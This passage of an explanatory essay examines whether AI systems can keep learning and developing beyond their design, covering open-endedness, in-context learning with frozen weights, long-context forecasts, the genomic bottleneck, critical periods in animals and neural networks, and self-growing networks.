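Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). It aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, and *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) described its planned systems as "superlearners". The funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it is not evidence that the idea works.

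### Open-endedness

An agent could learn for years and still stop producing anything new. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a definition of the kind of growth that would not stop. A system produces a series of artifacts, which might be designs, proofs or successive versions of itself. An observer studies the artifacts up to time t and tries to predict a later one, at time T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error of that prediction and E for its average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

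Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Novelty means that if the observer stops studying, something harder to predict will always come later. Learnability means that studying more of the past always helps. A television showing random static fails on novelty, because the observer soon learns all they can about it. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new patterns, it fails on learnability, because earlier patterns don't help predict the next. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which could learn nothing from it.

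Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended, although it was confined to Go. Its successive versions played moves that experts did not expect. The experts improved by studying those moves, but later versions still beat them. AlphaGo's learning rule never changed, so a system can be open-ended without getting better at learning.

AdA, an agent that learned in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible tasks, had a much broader range. Its training favoured the tasks from which it could learn most. Even so, novelty began to level off after about a month, because the tasks were not varied enough and the network was too small. This is one of the clearer cases of a general learner reaching limits set by its designers. Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended only over a stated period, because no experiment can confirm that it will stay open-ended for ever, and AdA's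 period was about one month.

Hughes and colleagues nevertheless think open-endedness is essential for any AI that surpasses people across a wide range of tasks, since it would have to keep making discoveries that are new to us. Training on a fixed dataset, however large, won't make a system open-ended. The system has to generate ideas, test them against evidence and choose what to learn next. They would start from models trained on human data, because these have learned something about what people find interesting and can steer the search towards it. This gives human knowledge a larger role than Sutton would like.

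If AdA's tasks and network limit it, one option is to let the system change them too. The computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed this in *AI-GAs* (2019), short for AI-generating algorithms. He says most researchers are trying to find all the components of intelligence by hand, and someone will then have to fit them together. He would instead have an outer learning process search for architectures, learning algorithms, and environments that keep providing suitable new problems.

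Clune mainly argues that learned components have tended to replace hand-designed ones in machine learning, and he expects the trend to reach the parts that people still design. He also points to evolution, a simple process that produced the human mind without an engineer. That shows such a process can work, but evolution took place across a whole planet over billions of years, so an artificial version could need an enormous amount of computation. The two-loop scheme of Dupoux and colleagues is similar but more modest, because people would still build the environments.

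### What people still choose

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within about a week, in *A Better Lesson* (2019). Convolutional networks, then the great success of computer vision, work well partly because their designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. People know that stop signs are red, but the networks had no comparable built-in help with colour, which is why one of them mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. Engineers could try to fix this with a much larger set of labelled pictures, but then the human knowledge would be in the labels. Brooks calls it sleight of hand to say that such systems succeed without human ingenuity, because people have only moved that ingenuity into the architecture, the data and the training schedule.

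The objection applies to every proposal in this section. Turing's teacher gives the rewards, Samuel decided that losing pieces was bad, and Silver and Sutton's user asks to get fitter. Clune's outer process needs some standard for judging what it finds. A further process could learn that standard, but it would need a standard of its own. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a project that includes Clune, avoids an endless series of such processes by letting agents rewrite their own improvement procedure. However, people still fixed the tasks and the scoring in its experiments.

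Sutton replies that he never wanted to start from nothing. He told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and that he stresses learning because the rest of the field neglects it. *The Bitter Lesson* argues for building in methods for making discoveries. On this reading, somebody has to choose a learning rule, a goal and a world to learn in, but the growth still comes from learning because those choices do not contain what the system later discovers.

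This answer is good for some inputs and poor for others. Samuel had to fix the sign of P only once, and that choice worked equally well when the program was a beginner and when it was a strong player. The rules of a game are similar. Samuel's list of features was different, because the program needed better features to keep improving and only he could write them. Brooks is right about labelled pictures, which are like the features because each new task needs more of them. His example of convolution is weaker, because one design served a great many vision tasks. The transformer, which lacks convolution's built-in assumption, now handles images well too, though it tends to need more data.

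It is harder to say whether rewards count as further engineering. A game can use the same reward indefinitely, but an agent working in an office or a laboratory might need a new one for every kind of task, and people would then be back to supplying its abilities one at a time. Silver and Sutton's network for turning requests into rewards is meant to prevent this, and their case outside games depends heavily on whether it would work. Javed's question about the engineers' vacation is also a fair test of his own project. An Oak Lab agent would pass if it kept mastering unfamiliar tasks while nobody adjusted its rewards, its learning rule or its surroundings. Sutton hopes to have the learning method for such an agent in the next couple of years.

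## The view that a trained model can keep learning with its weights frozen

Some people who build language models doubt that an agent needs the constantly changing weights Sutton wants. They think engineers can train a general learner once, on a very wide range of material, and that it will then learn what each job requires from the text it works on and the notes it keeps. On this view, engineers are responsible for the first part of a system's development, and the rest comes from learning.

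### How a fixed network can learn

A transformer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token it reads. Attention lets the hidden states of later tokens draw on those of earlier ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that in-context learning changes only these hidden states. Saved notes affect hidden states in the same way as any other text in the input.

Nobody has to program this ability. Suppose a network trains on a huge number of sequences, each produced by a different rule. Memorising one rule helps with very few of them, so gradient descent favours weights that work out the rule from the start of a sequence and apply it to the rest. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, trained a transformer to reduce this error:

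J(θ) = E[ Σⱼ loss( f(θ; D₁…Dⱼ₋₁, xⱼ), yⱼ ) ]

D is a task, made up of examples x with their answers y, and f is the network with weights θ. The network predicts the answer to each example after seeing all the earlier examples with their answers. The sum runs over the examples in a task, and E averages over tasks. The better a network uses the earlier examples, the lower its error, so gradient descent gradually builds a second learning procedure that runs inside the network.

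In a simple case, that second procedure is just counting. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, used sequences in which the chance of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. Suppose a network reads

A B A C A B C A B A

and has to predict what comes next. Earlier in the sequence, B followed A three times and C followed it once, so a sensible prediction is B with a probability of 75% and C with 25%. A network that only counted letters would favour A, which makes up half the sequence, although A has never followed A. If the sequence is B A C A C A B A C A instead, the same network with the same weights should give C the 75%.

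Gibson and colleagues found that small transformers learn this general procedure only if their training includes enough different sets of probabilities. With too few, the network stores each set in its weights and uses the sequence to identify which one applies. This takes fewer symbols than counting but fails on any set that was not in the training data.

Kirsch and colleagues found a similar threshold with pictures. They made thousands of tasks from one collection of handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels and shuffling the labels differently for each task. The transformer needed at least 8,192 tasks before it could learn unfamiliar ones. After training only on digits, it could learn to sort scrambled pictures of clothing. Given 99 labelled examples, it classified the next picture correctly 62% of the time, compared with 51% for a network that learned from the same examples by ordinary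 gradient descent. It scored only 19% on small photographs of animals and vehicles, where guessing would score 10%. People had supplied the pictures, the scrambling method and every label, but nobody had written the procedure the transformer used to learn from the 99 examples.

Researchers still disagree about what that procedure is in large language models. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes two main accounts. In one, the network infers which already learned task applies. In the other, its layers carry out something like gradient descent. For example, suppose the task is to find a w such that y ≈ wx for some pairs of numbers x and y. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent on the squared error gives w = ηΣxᵢyᵢ, so the prediction for a new input x′ is ηΣyᵢ(xᵢx′). A simple form of attention can compute this sum by comparing the new input with each earlier one and adding up the earlier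 answers, weighted by those comparisons.

The first account suggests a limit on what a frozen model can learn. Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that inference can only choose among the hypotheses available to it, so more context won't help if the right one is missing. The clothing result shows that a network can go somewhat beyond the tasks it trained on, but the photographs show that this ability can fade quickly.

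### The bet on long contexts

Patel doubts that learning with frozen weights will be enough, but he sets out the case for it in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026. The laboratories train models on millions of tasks with checkable results, in thousands of different environments. They are betting that this produces general problem-solving skills, including the ability to keep making progress for weeks on an open-ended task. Patel estimates that the training is a millionth as efficient as human learning per example, but a company pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. After that, the outcome depends on how well the model learns within a session. People often say a new employee takes six months to become worth the cost, and if six months of experience fitted into the model's context, nobody would need to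 update the weights.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defended much of this in February 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel asked again why companies pay for training on particular pieces of software if models can learn on the job. Amodei replied that the aim is breadth, and that Anthropic is not trying to cover every skill. He compared this training to that of the early language models GPT-1 and GPT-2. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow range of mostly literary text and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the internet and began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices it had never seen, a model could continue the pattern with a rough linear regression. Amodei expects that reinforcement learning will also generalise as the tasks become more varied.

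Amodei's best example is programming. A new employee may need months to understand a large codebase, but a model can read it into its context. He said unfamiliarity with the code was not among the main complaints he saw about Claude Code. Patel objected that a codebase is a written record of the job, and that few other jobs have one as complete.

More jobs might have a record that a model could use if people wrote more down. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who writes the newsletter Interconnects, knows of nobody who has put all the relevant context of their job into a form a model can easily read. He cites an estimate that everything he has published there comes to 500,000 tokens, which would fit in an existing model's context window, though he had not tried it. The forum post *Prosaic Continual Learning* makes the stronger claim that context and memory can replace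 weight updates for most practical purposes. One reason it gives is that updating a model during use tends to destroy earlier abilities, or else achieves little because useful data is scarce.

Amodei is more cautious, describing in-context learning as similar to human learning on the job, but somewhat weaker and shorter-term. A million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read, which is much less than six months' work.

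### The Anthropic forecasts

In a July 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Amodei said there was perhaps some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems", and that it would be solved by scale and a slightly different way of thinking. He saw no reason in machine learning why a context could not hold 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. He also thought AI would transform the economy even if nobody ever solved continual learning, since ten million Nobel prize winners who could not absorb anything new would still make a lot of discoveries. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

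Douglas's forecast runs out in less than a month, and it looks wrong if he meant a widely used model that keeps learning new skills by updating its weights. In May 2026, the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen described a growing sense that continual learning is one of the areas where AI is furthest behind people (*What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Infinite Faculty). In August, Patel was still writing about what would change once continual learning arrived. In late November, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) described models as "normally trained and then frozen", while reporting an experiment in which a model repaired its own damaged weights.

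People can disagree about what would be "satisfying." Amodei counts longer contexts as one way to achieve continual learning, so a supporter of this view could say that an agent with a long context and good notes is close enough. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on the subject, set a much higher standard. He told the publication Transformer that to learn at a human level, a system would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and absorb what it learned without overwriting older memories.

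It is too early to judge Amodei's forecast. He gave no date in 2025, and in February 2026 he saw a good chance of a solution within a year or two. The longest context windows in commercial use in early 2026 held one to two million tokens, and the 100 million words he described would need more than fifty times as many. He regards reaching that length as an engineering problem, because companies have to train models on longer inputs and find the memory to run them.

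### Patel's reply

Patel's first objection in June 2026 was that tasks must be repeatable as well as checkable. A thousand copies of an agent can attempt the same programming problem, each with an identical copy of the code. They can't all go through the same checkout on Amazon's website, because Amazon would detect and block them. Patel thinks this helps explain why models had improved more slowly at using computers than at programming. Developers can build imitation websites, and he expects AI to make that much easier. But nobody can rerun an election or the founding of a company a thousand times to find out which decision mattered.

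Supporters of the bet can reply that a model trained on enough repeatable tasks will also handle tasks that aren't repeatable. Patel accepts that only experiments can settle this. He suspects that the skills don't carry over so easily, partly because Amodei had told him that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. If so, Patel doubts that training on office tasks will prepare a model to build a business. The comparison is weak evidence for his conclusion, as he half admits.

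Patel's second objection is that some of the most useful information, such as how an organisation really works and what mistakes the model tends to make there, appears only when people use the model. A long context can capture this for one user, but other users don't benefit. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who gets more and more case studies but is never allowed to take an internship.

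The third is that context uses memory for every token. A transformer saves some of its calculations for each token it has read, so that it doesn't have to repeat them. Engineers call this store the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values" that attention uses. Llama 3 70B, a model that Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers and saves 2,048 numbers per token in each, at two bytes per number, which comes to about 320 kilobytes. Patel compares this with the space that training leaves for each token in the weights:

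Weights: 70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion training tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token

Context: 320 kilobytes × 8 bits per byte ≈ 2.6 million bits per token

Ratio: 2.6 million ÷ 0.075 ≈ 35 million

Patel gives this as a reason why models learn from far fewer examples in context than in training, and why contexts can't simply keep growing. The figures support the second point well. After about 430,000 tokens, the cache would use more memory than the model's weights. A context of 100 million words would need around 40 terabytes for a single user. Newer designs can compress the cache or read only part of it, and Patel doesn't think the architecture is the main obstacle.

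The figures are a poor measure of learning. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to record which one appeared. The rest of the 2.6 million bits hold results that the network computed from the text and its weights, and could recompute if they were deleted. The cache also grows by the same amount for a useful correction as for gibberish with the same number of tokens.

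The training figure is no better as a measure of knowledge. Training the same model on twice as much text would halve the bits per token, although the model would probably know more. A 16-bit weight also doesn't hold 16 bits of remembered data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) tested how much random data a model could store and found about 3.6 bits per weight, within the range of two to four that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) draws from earlier research. If that holds for Llama 3 70B, which is far larger than the models they tested, Patel's ratio rises from 35 million to more than 150 million, with no change in the model's abilities. Morris and colleagues also found that once a model's capacity is full, it memorises less of each text and begins to generalise, so a model can store less about each example while learning more from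 all of them.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, drew a more modest conclusion when Patel raised an earlier version of the comparison with him on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025. He called what a model keeps from training a "hazy recollection" and compared the context to working memory. A model asked about a book will often answer roughly correctly, but it does much better with the chapter in its context. This improvement comes from access to information and doesn't show whether the model has gained a skill.

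### Notes, skills and a fair comparison

Notes save memory, since a page can summarise weeks of work, but Patel rejects them as a general solution in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026). He imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each one tries it once and writes notes for the next. He says no set of notes will enable the last student to play well at the first attempt, however long the line is.

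The comparison is fair for skills that people can't put into words, but less so for much office work, which consists largely of facts, procedures and preferences that people can write down. An agent can also save a working program and run it in the next session without relearning how to write it. And because a trained model isn't a beginner, its notes only have to cover what is specific to the job.

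Both sides expect an agent to improve during a long session. They disagree about whether the gains last after the session ends, whether they keep accumulating over hundreds of tasks, and whether they transfer to work that the agent's notes don't describe. A reset test with the weights frozen throughout would measure all three, provided nobody tidied the notes during the test.

Showing that weight updates are unnecessary would require another comparison. Two copies of a model could do the same work for several months, one storing its experience only in context and notes, and the other also training on it. If Patel is right, the first copy should stop improving while the second continues to improve, especially at skills that are hard to describe. If the two continued to perform equally well on unfamiliar tasks, that would be strong evidence that the weights don't need updating.

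## What biological development shows and where the comparison fails

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, and that animals learn quickly because they are born with highly structured brains. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that a person's abilities come mainly from learning within one lifetime. Patel's comparison of AI models with new employees invites that assumption, as does Turing's aim of educating a machine as people educate a child.

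### The genomic bottleneck

Zador's argument starts from a sum. The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides. Each is one of four kinds, so it carries 2 bits:

Genome: 3 billion nucleotides × 2 bits = 6 billion bits

The brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with more than a thousand synapses, or connections to other neurons. That makes roughly 100 trillion synapses. To name the neuron at the far end of one synapse, a list has to pick one out of 100 billion, which takes log₂(100 billion), or about 37 bits:

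Full wiring list: 100 trillion synapses × 37 bits = 3,700 trillion bits

The list is about 600,000 times too long for the genome, even if the genome described only the brain. A small animal's list can fit. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so at 9 bits per synapse its list needs only about 63,000 bits. The wiring is also largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain.

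A mammal's genome must therefore hold rules for wiring a brain. Such rules can be very short. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" would wire a grid of any size. Zador uses the term "genomic bottleneck" for the compression of a brain's wiring into a genome.

Both sides of the debate can cite this result. Someone who favours general learning methods can argue that the genome is far too small to contain what an adult knows, so experience must supply the rest. Someone who stresses design can reply that 6 billion bits can hold a lot of design, much more than the code that defines a transformer and its training, and that natural selection refined it over hundreds of millions of years.

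The calculation can't show which of the two is right, because it measures the information needed to list every connection, not the information that behaviour depends on. Many different wirings might work equally well, and a short rule can produce a large, orderly structure without any learning. Zador's other example of a short rule is an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. That rule is short because the network has to learn nearly everything else, so Sutton could use the same example to support his view.

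Zador suspects that the genomic bottleneck is useful. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so a larger human genome was possible. A small genome can't encode a detailed solution to each problem, so it favours generic rules, which are more likely to work in new conditions. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* turned this idea into a training method for artificial networks, with an outer loop for evolution and an inner loop for learning. Compressing the network's wiring into a much smaller "genome" guided it towards simple, reusable circuit patterns.

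### What animals can do without practice

A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Zador also describes closely related species of deer mice whose burrows differ greatly in length and complexity. When mothers of one species raise pups of another, the pups still dig like their biological parents.

Even a newborn animal could have learned something before it was tested. *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity* (Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert, 2024) largely ruled this out for a reflex that makes zebrafish larvae swim along with a moving pattern. Raising larvae in the dark had no effect on the reflex's development. Larvae raised in an anaesthetic that stopped their neurons from firing performed the reflex with 75–90% accuracy after the drug had washed out. This is strong evidence that a working circuit can form without experience,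 though the behaviour is simple and a larval fish has a small brain.

Zador explains why evolution should favour circuits that work well at birth. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while a competitor starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. If they end up equally capable, the first will win, because more of its young survive the month. Learning is useful when the world varies too much for a fixed behaviour to work. A fruit-eating animal might be born with a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

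Innate structure and experience often work together. When young rats first leave the nest and explore, certain neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, immediately begin to respond to particular places. The tendency to form this map of places is innate, but its contents depend on where the rat has been.

### What experience can change

The most striking evidence on the other side comes from an experiment on newborn ferrets. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) cut off the normal input to the auditory relay station, and nerve fibres from the eyes grew into it instead. The auditory cortex, which normally handles sound, therefore developed with visual input.

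In a normal visual cortex, many neurons respond best to lines at one angle, and neurons that prefer the same angle sit together. The rewired auditory cortex developed this arrangement too, and its neurons were as selective as those in the visual cortex, but their layout was less orderly. At some points, patches for all the angles meet like the vanes of a pinwheel. Sharma and colleagues counted 1.1 such points per square millimetre in four rewired animals, compared with 4.5 in three normal ones. The connections between distant neurons were partway between the usual visual and auditory patterns.

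A later experiment showed that the animals could use this cortex to see. Rewired ferrets responded to light in the affected part of their visual field as light rather than sound, and they lost this ability when researchers destroyed the rewired area. They could also tell wide stripes from narrow ones, though less finely than with normal vision.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept these findings but doubt that the auditory cortex took on a new kind of computation. Detecting a light requires only a general ability to detect signals, and nobody showed that the ferrets used their new sensitivity to angles. They conclude that the cortex cannot take on arbitrary functions, even early in life, because its basic structure limits what experience can do.

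The ferret experiments show that input shapes the cortex's detailed wiring, but not that the cortex started without any structure. The auditory cortex may have handled visual signals well because it already had a suitable circuit. Zador notes that the visual and auditory areas have very similar wiring, perhaps because evolution found one good design and reused it. Such a design would be close to the general learning method that Sutton wants, except that it took evolution a very long time to produce.

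Human infants lose some abilities as they gain others. Dupoux and colleagues describe how six-month-olds can tell individual monkeys' faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months have specialised in human faces. Between six and twelve months, infants also get better at distinguishing the sounds of their native language and worse at distinguishing foreign ones. They must learn this, because they aren't born knowing which language they will hear. But face perception also has some innate structure, because monkeys raised without seeing a face still prefer faces when they first see them.

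### Critical periods in animals

Some experiences must happen early in life for an animal to develop normally. In the early 1960s, the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one eye of newborn kittens closed for at least a month. After they reopened the eye, more than 98% of the neurons they recorded in the primary visual cortex did not respond to it, according to the review *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation*.

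Lack of use can't be the whole explanation, because closing both eyes did less harm than closing one. After both were closed, more than half the neurons still responded to both eyes. Hubel and Wiesel concluded that the eyes compete for neurons, and that an open eye takes over neurons that a closed eye would otherwise have kept.

The effect of closing an eye depended on the cat's age. *Treatment of amblyopia in the adult*, a review of research on lazy eye, reports that kittens became vulnerable near the start of their fourth week, remained highly vulnerable from the sixth to the eighth week, and were safe after the third month. Closing an adult cat's eye had no detectable effect.

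Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, dispute the first of those dates. Neurons in the visual cortex respond to images soon after the eyes open, and spontaneous activity in the retina shapes the cortex even earlier, so it would be odd if learning then stopped for a week or more until the critical period began. They think researchers missed the early effects because they measured which eye dominates each neuron, which has no clear connection with how well an animal sees. On their account, only the end of a critical period is real, and learning is continuous until the cortex makes some of its results permanent, which gives later stages of processing a stable foundation.

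The roles of genes and experience also divide more finely than they do in the usual debate. Chemical gradients lay out the areas of the cortex before birth. The cortex's responses to the eye on the opposite side of the head then develop largely without vision, while its responses to the eye on the same side require it.

### Critical periods in networks

The usual explanation for critical periods is that chemical changes make the brain's connections harder to alter as it matures. An artificial network has no such chemistry, so *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) used one to test whether learning alone could produce critical periods.

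They trained networks to recognise objects in small colour pictures, 32 pixels on each side. To imitate a cataract, they blurred each picture by shrinking it to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging it again. After a chosen number of epochs, or passes through the training data, they removed the blur. They then trained every network on clear pictures for 160 more epochs, however long the blur had lasted.

If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up with one trained only on clear pictures, and it made up to three times as many errors. In another version, the blur lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving rapidly, and little or none when it began much later. The curves look much like those for kittens.

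Networks recovered fully after training on upside-down pictures or with shuffled labels, and even pure noise did less lasting harm than blur. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network learns nothing about pictures from noise, but learns from blur that pictures contain no fine detail. Similarly, raising animals in complete darkness can extend their critical period and cause milder problems.

To see what had changed inside the network, they measured how strongly its answers depended on its weights:

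tr(F) = E‖∇ log p(y | x)‖²

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to answer y for picture x, and E averages over pictures and answers. A high value means small changes to the weights would alter the answers a lot. The value rose quickly early in training and then fell, even as accuracy kept improving. Networks were most vulnerable to blur when the value was high. After a long period of blur, the network relied on its last layers, while the middle layers, which normally handle finer detail, stayed underdeveloped.

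A critic could blame the training schedule, since a falling learning rate makes a network harder to change. But the effect also appeared with a constant learning rate. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, then found it in networks so simple that they could work out the mathematics. Each layer of a linear network only multiplies and adds. Take two pathways, A and B, standing for two eyes, with two weights each:

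output = a₁a₂ + b₁b₂

change in a₁ ∝ a₂ × (target − output)

change in b₁ ∝ b₂ × (target − output)

Suppose the output is 6 short of its target, a₂ is 2 and b₂ is 0.1. Then a₁ changes in proportion to 6 × 2 = 12 and b₁ in proportion to 6 × 0.1 = 0.6, so pathway A, which is already ahead, grows faster. Both stop changing once the output matches the target. If researchers block B until A has learned the task, B has no error left to learn from when they unblock it. With more layers, each change depends on the product of more weights, so a head start has a larger effect.

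Kleinman and colleagues confirmed this in a network with four layers in each pathway. Blocking B for the first 150 epochs left A with every feature, while blocking it late made almost no difference. They also used the network to reproduce an animal experiment in which a small injury to the open eye let the closed eye keep the corresponding part of its vision. When they removed one feature from A, B learned only that feature.

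The combined output was correct in all these cases, so the network as a whole had lost no ability. Another experiment did test for lost ability, by having networks fill in missing numbers in a table. Training first on a more complicated table made a three-layer network worse at a simpler one, but only when it was given just 2,000 of the 10,000 entries. This effect disappeared with 3,000 or more.

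The last result suggests that a bad start does permanent harm only when later experience is too scarce to correct it. The blurred-picture networks were trained repeatedly on the same limited set of pictures, so more training gave them little that was new. Still, neither kind of network could detect that its early data was poor, and people both introduced the problem and ended it.

### Machines that build themselves

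The networks in these experiments had a fixed number of weights, which limited what training could produce. A network that adds neurons as it learns can exceed that limit.

Steven Quartz and Terrence Sejnowski made a similar argument about the brain in 1997. In their view, which they called neural constructivism, experience makes neurons grow new branches and connections, so the brain's capacity for learning expands as it learns. The rival view was that the brain first grows too many connections and experience then selects among them. There is evidence of both processes. In the visual cortex of macaques, for example, the number of synapses rises rapidly early in life and then declines.

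Artificial networks that grow are older than that debate. In cascade-correlation, which Scott Fahlman and Christian Lebiere introduced in 1990, a network starts with only inputs and outputs. When its error stops falling, the program trains several candidate neurons to match the remaining error, adds the best one, freezes its incoming weights and continues. The data determine how many neurons the network ends up with, but Fahlman and Lebiere set the rules for when to add a neuron, how to choose it and when to stop.

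*FlowGenesis* (Kazanskii, October 2026) describes a network that both adds and removes neurons. The program records how much each neuron's average activity changes from one batch of data to the next. It splits neurons whose activity keeps changing a lot and deletes those whose activity stays low and steady. On pictures of clothing, networks that started with 20, 40, 80 or 160 neurons all ended with between 51 and 62 on average. This looks like a system finding the right size for its task.

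Although the network grew automatically, its final size depended heavily on how much change Kazanskii required for a split. Raising this threshold from 0.15 to 0.45 reduced the final network from about 155 neurons to 20. Splitting the eligible neurons with the least change, instead of the most, gave networks of nearly the same size and accuracy.

In *Structure as Computation*, Zhou (2026) simulated development from a single stem cell, using growth rules inferred from the activity of 15 genes in developing mouse cells. The simulation produced 5,000 cells, of which 85 became mature neurons. Zhou kept the connections among these neurons fixed and used gradient descent to train only the weights leading into and out of the group. After one epoch, the network recognised 92% of handwritten digits.

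Zhou credits the developmental rules for the network's fast learning, because a random network of the same density learned more slowly. This evidence is weak because small ordinary networks commonly pass 90% on these digits in one epoch, and the trained input weights in Zhou's design also let information bypass the fixed connections. The paper reports 200,400 synapses among the 85 neurons, but a table with one entry for every pair has only 7,225 entries, so it is unclear what density the random network matched. Evolution supplied some of the rules, but Zhou chose the genes, how far neurons connect and when they mature.

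Developmental robotics applies the same idea to bodies. Infants start out short-sighted, and their muscles tend to move together, so they have less to see and fewer movements to control. Some researchers therefore lock most of a robot's joints at first and free them as it learns, on a schedule the researchers set. Others build robots that seek out whatever they can learn most from, using a rule the researchers wrote for what counts as interesting.

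### Evolution, childhood or neither

A child's development also follows a timetable that is only partly set by learning. Genes help determine when the brain's inhibitory neurons mature and when some of its connections become hard to change. Experience can shift this timing, as it did in the animals raised in darkness, and Achille and colleagues suggest that the brain may lose connections partly because it has finished learning. Even so, biological development includes evolved changes, beyond those due to learning, that the body carries out years after birth.

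This makes it hard to say what pretraining corresponds to. Zador thinks training a network corresponds to both evolution and learning, and that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning". Karpathy has similarly described pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution. The comparison suits people who think a model can keep learning with its weights frozen. On their view, pretraining produces something like a newborn with good instincts, and humanlike learning happens in context.

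Pretraining differs from evolution in two large ways. First, evolution can pass on only what fits in the genome, while pretraining sets the weights directly. Olmo 3's weights take up 512 billion bits, about 85 times as many as the human genome, and store particular facts as well as general rules. Second, evolution gets very little information from each life, essentially the number of offspring, while pretraining measures an error for every token.

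Pretraining resembles childhood in that experience changes the strength of connections and the learner acquires a language. But Olmo 3 trained on tens of thousands of times as many words as a person hears in a lifetime. A child also chooses where to look and what to try, while a model in pretraining doesn't choose the text it receives.

Pretraining therefore matches neither evolution nor childhood well, and choosing one of them can decide by definition whether a model develops beyond its initial design. If we treat pretraining as evolution, Olmo 3's progress from gibberish to mathematics was part of its design, and its development begins at release. The same progress counts as development if we treat pretraining as childhood, but a released model is then an adult that has stopped learning.

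A comparison with children is fairer if it separates teaching from changes to the learner's design. Parents and teachers supply examples and corrections for years, but nobody revises a child's genome or learning rules during that time. An equivalent machine could start with a very elaborate design, including a timetable for its own later changes, as long as its engineers did not alter that design afterward.

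## What determines the stages a network passes through in training

Engineers divide training into phases, but a network often passes through stages of its own within a single phase. Its error barely falls for a long time, then drops quickly, and afterwards the network can do something it couldn't do before. Nobody programs these changes or chooses when they happen, and gradient descent makes the same kind of small adjustment throughout.

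### How a smooth rule produces steps

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) found one cause by studying networks simple enough to solve exactly. The networks learned which properties belong to which things. One small example used a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Both animals can move, but only the canary can fly. Their analysis splits such data into patterns, each linking a group of things to a group of properties. The difference between animals and plants accounts for more of the data than the difference between birds and fish, so it is a stronger pattern.

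Take one pattern of strength s and a two-layer linear network, like the simplest one in Kleinman and colleagues' work on critical periods. Let u and v be the weights that carry the pattern through the first and second layers. Their product, a = uv, measures how much of the pattern the network has learned. The two weights change by the same rule as in that work:

τ du/dt = v(s − a)

τ dv/dt = u(s − a)

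Here τ is a unit of time, which is longer when the learning rate is smaller. If u and v start equal they stay equal, and the two equations combine into one:

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Learning is slow at first because a is small, and slow at the end because little error remains. In between it is fast, so the curve is S-shaped. Starting from a₀, the solution is:

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

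Setting a to s/2 gives the time at which the network has learned half the pattern:

t = (τ/2s) ln((s − a₀)/a₀)

If a₀ is 0.01, a pattern of strength 4 reaches half strength at (τ/8) ln 399, or about 0.75τ, and a pattern of strength 1 does so at (τ/2) ln 99, or about 2.30τ. The strong pattern is 90% complete at 1.02τ, before the weak one is 10% complete at 1.20τ. Learning would therefore appear to happen in two separate steps, although the network trained on all the data from the beginning.

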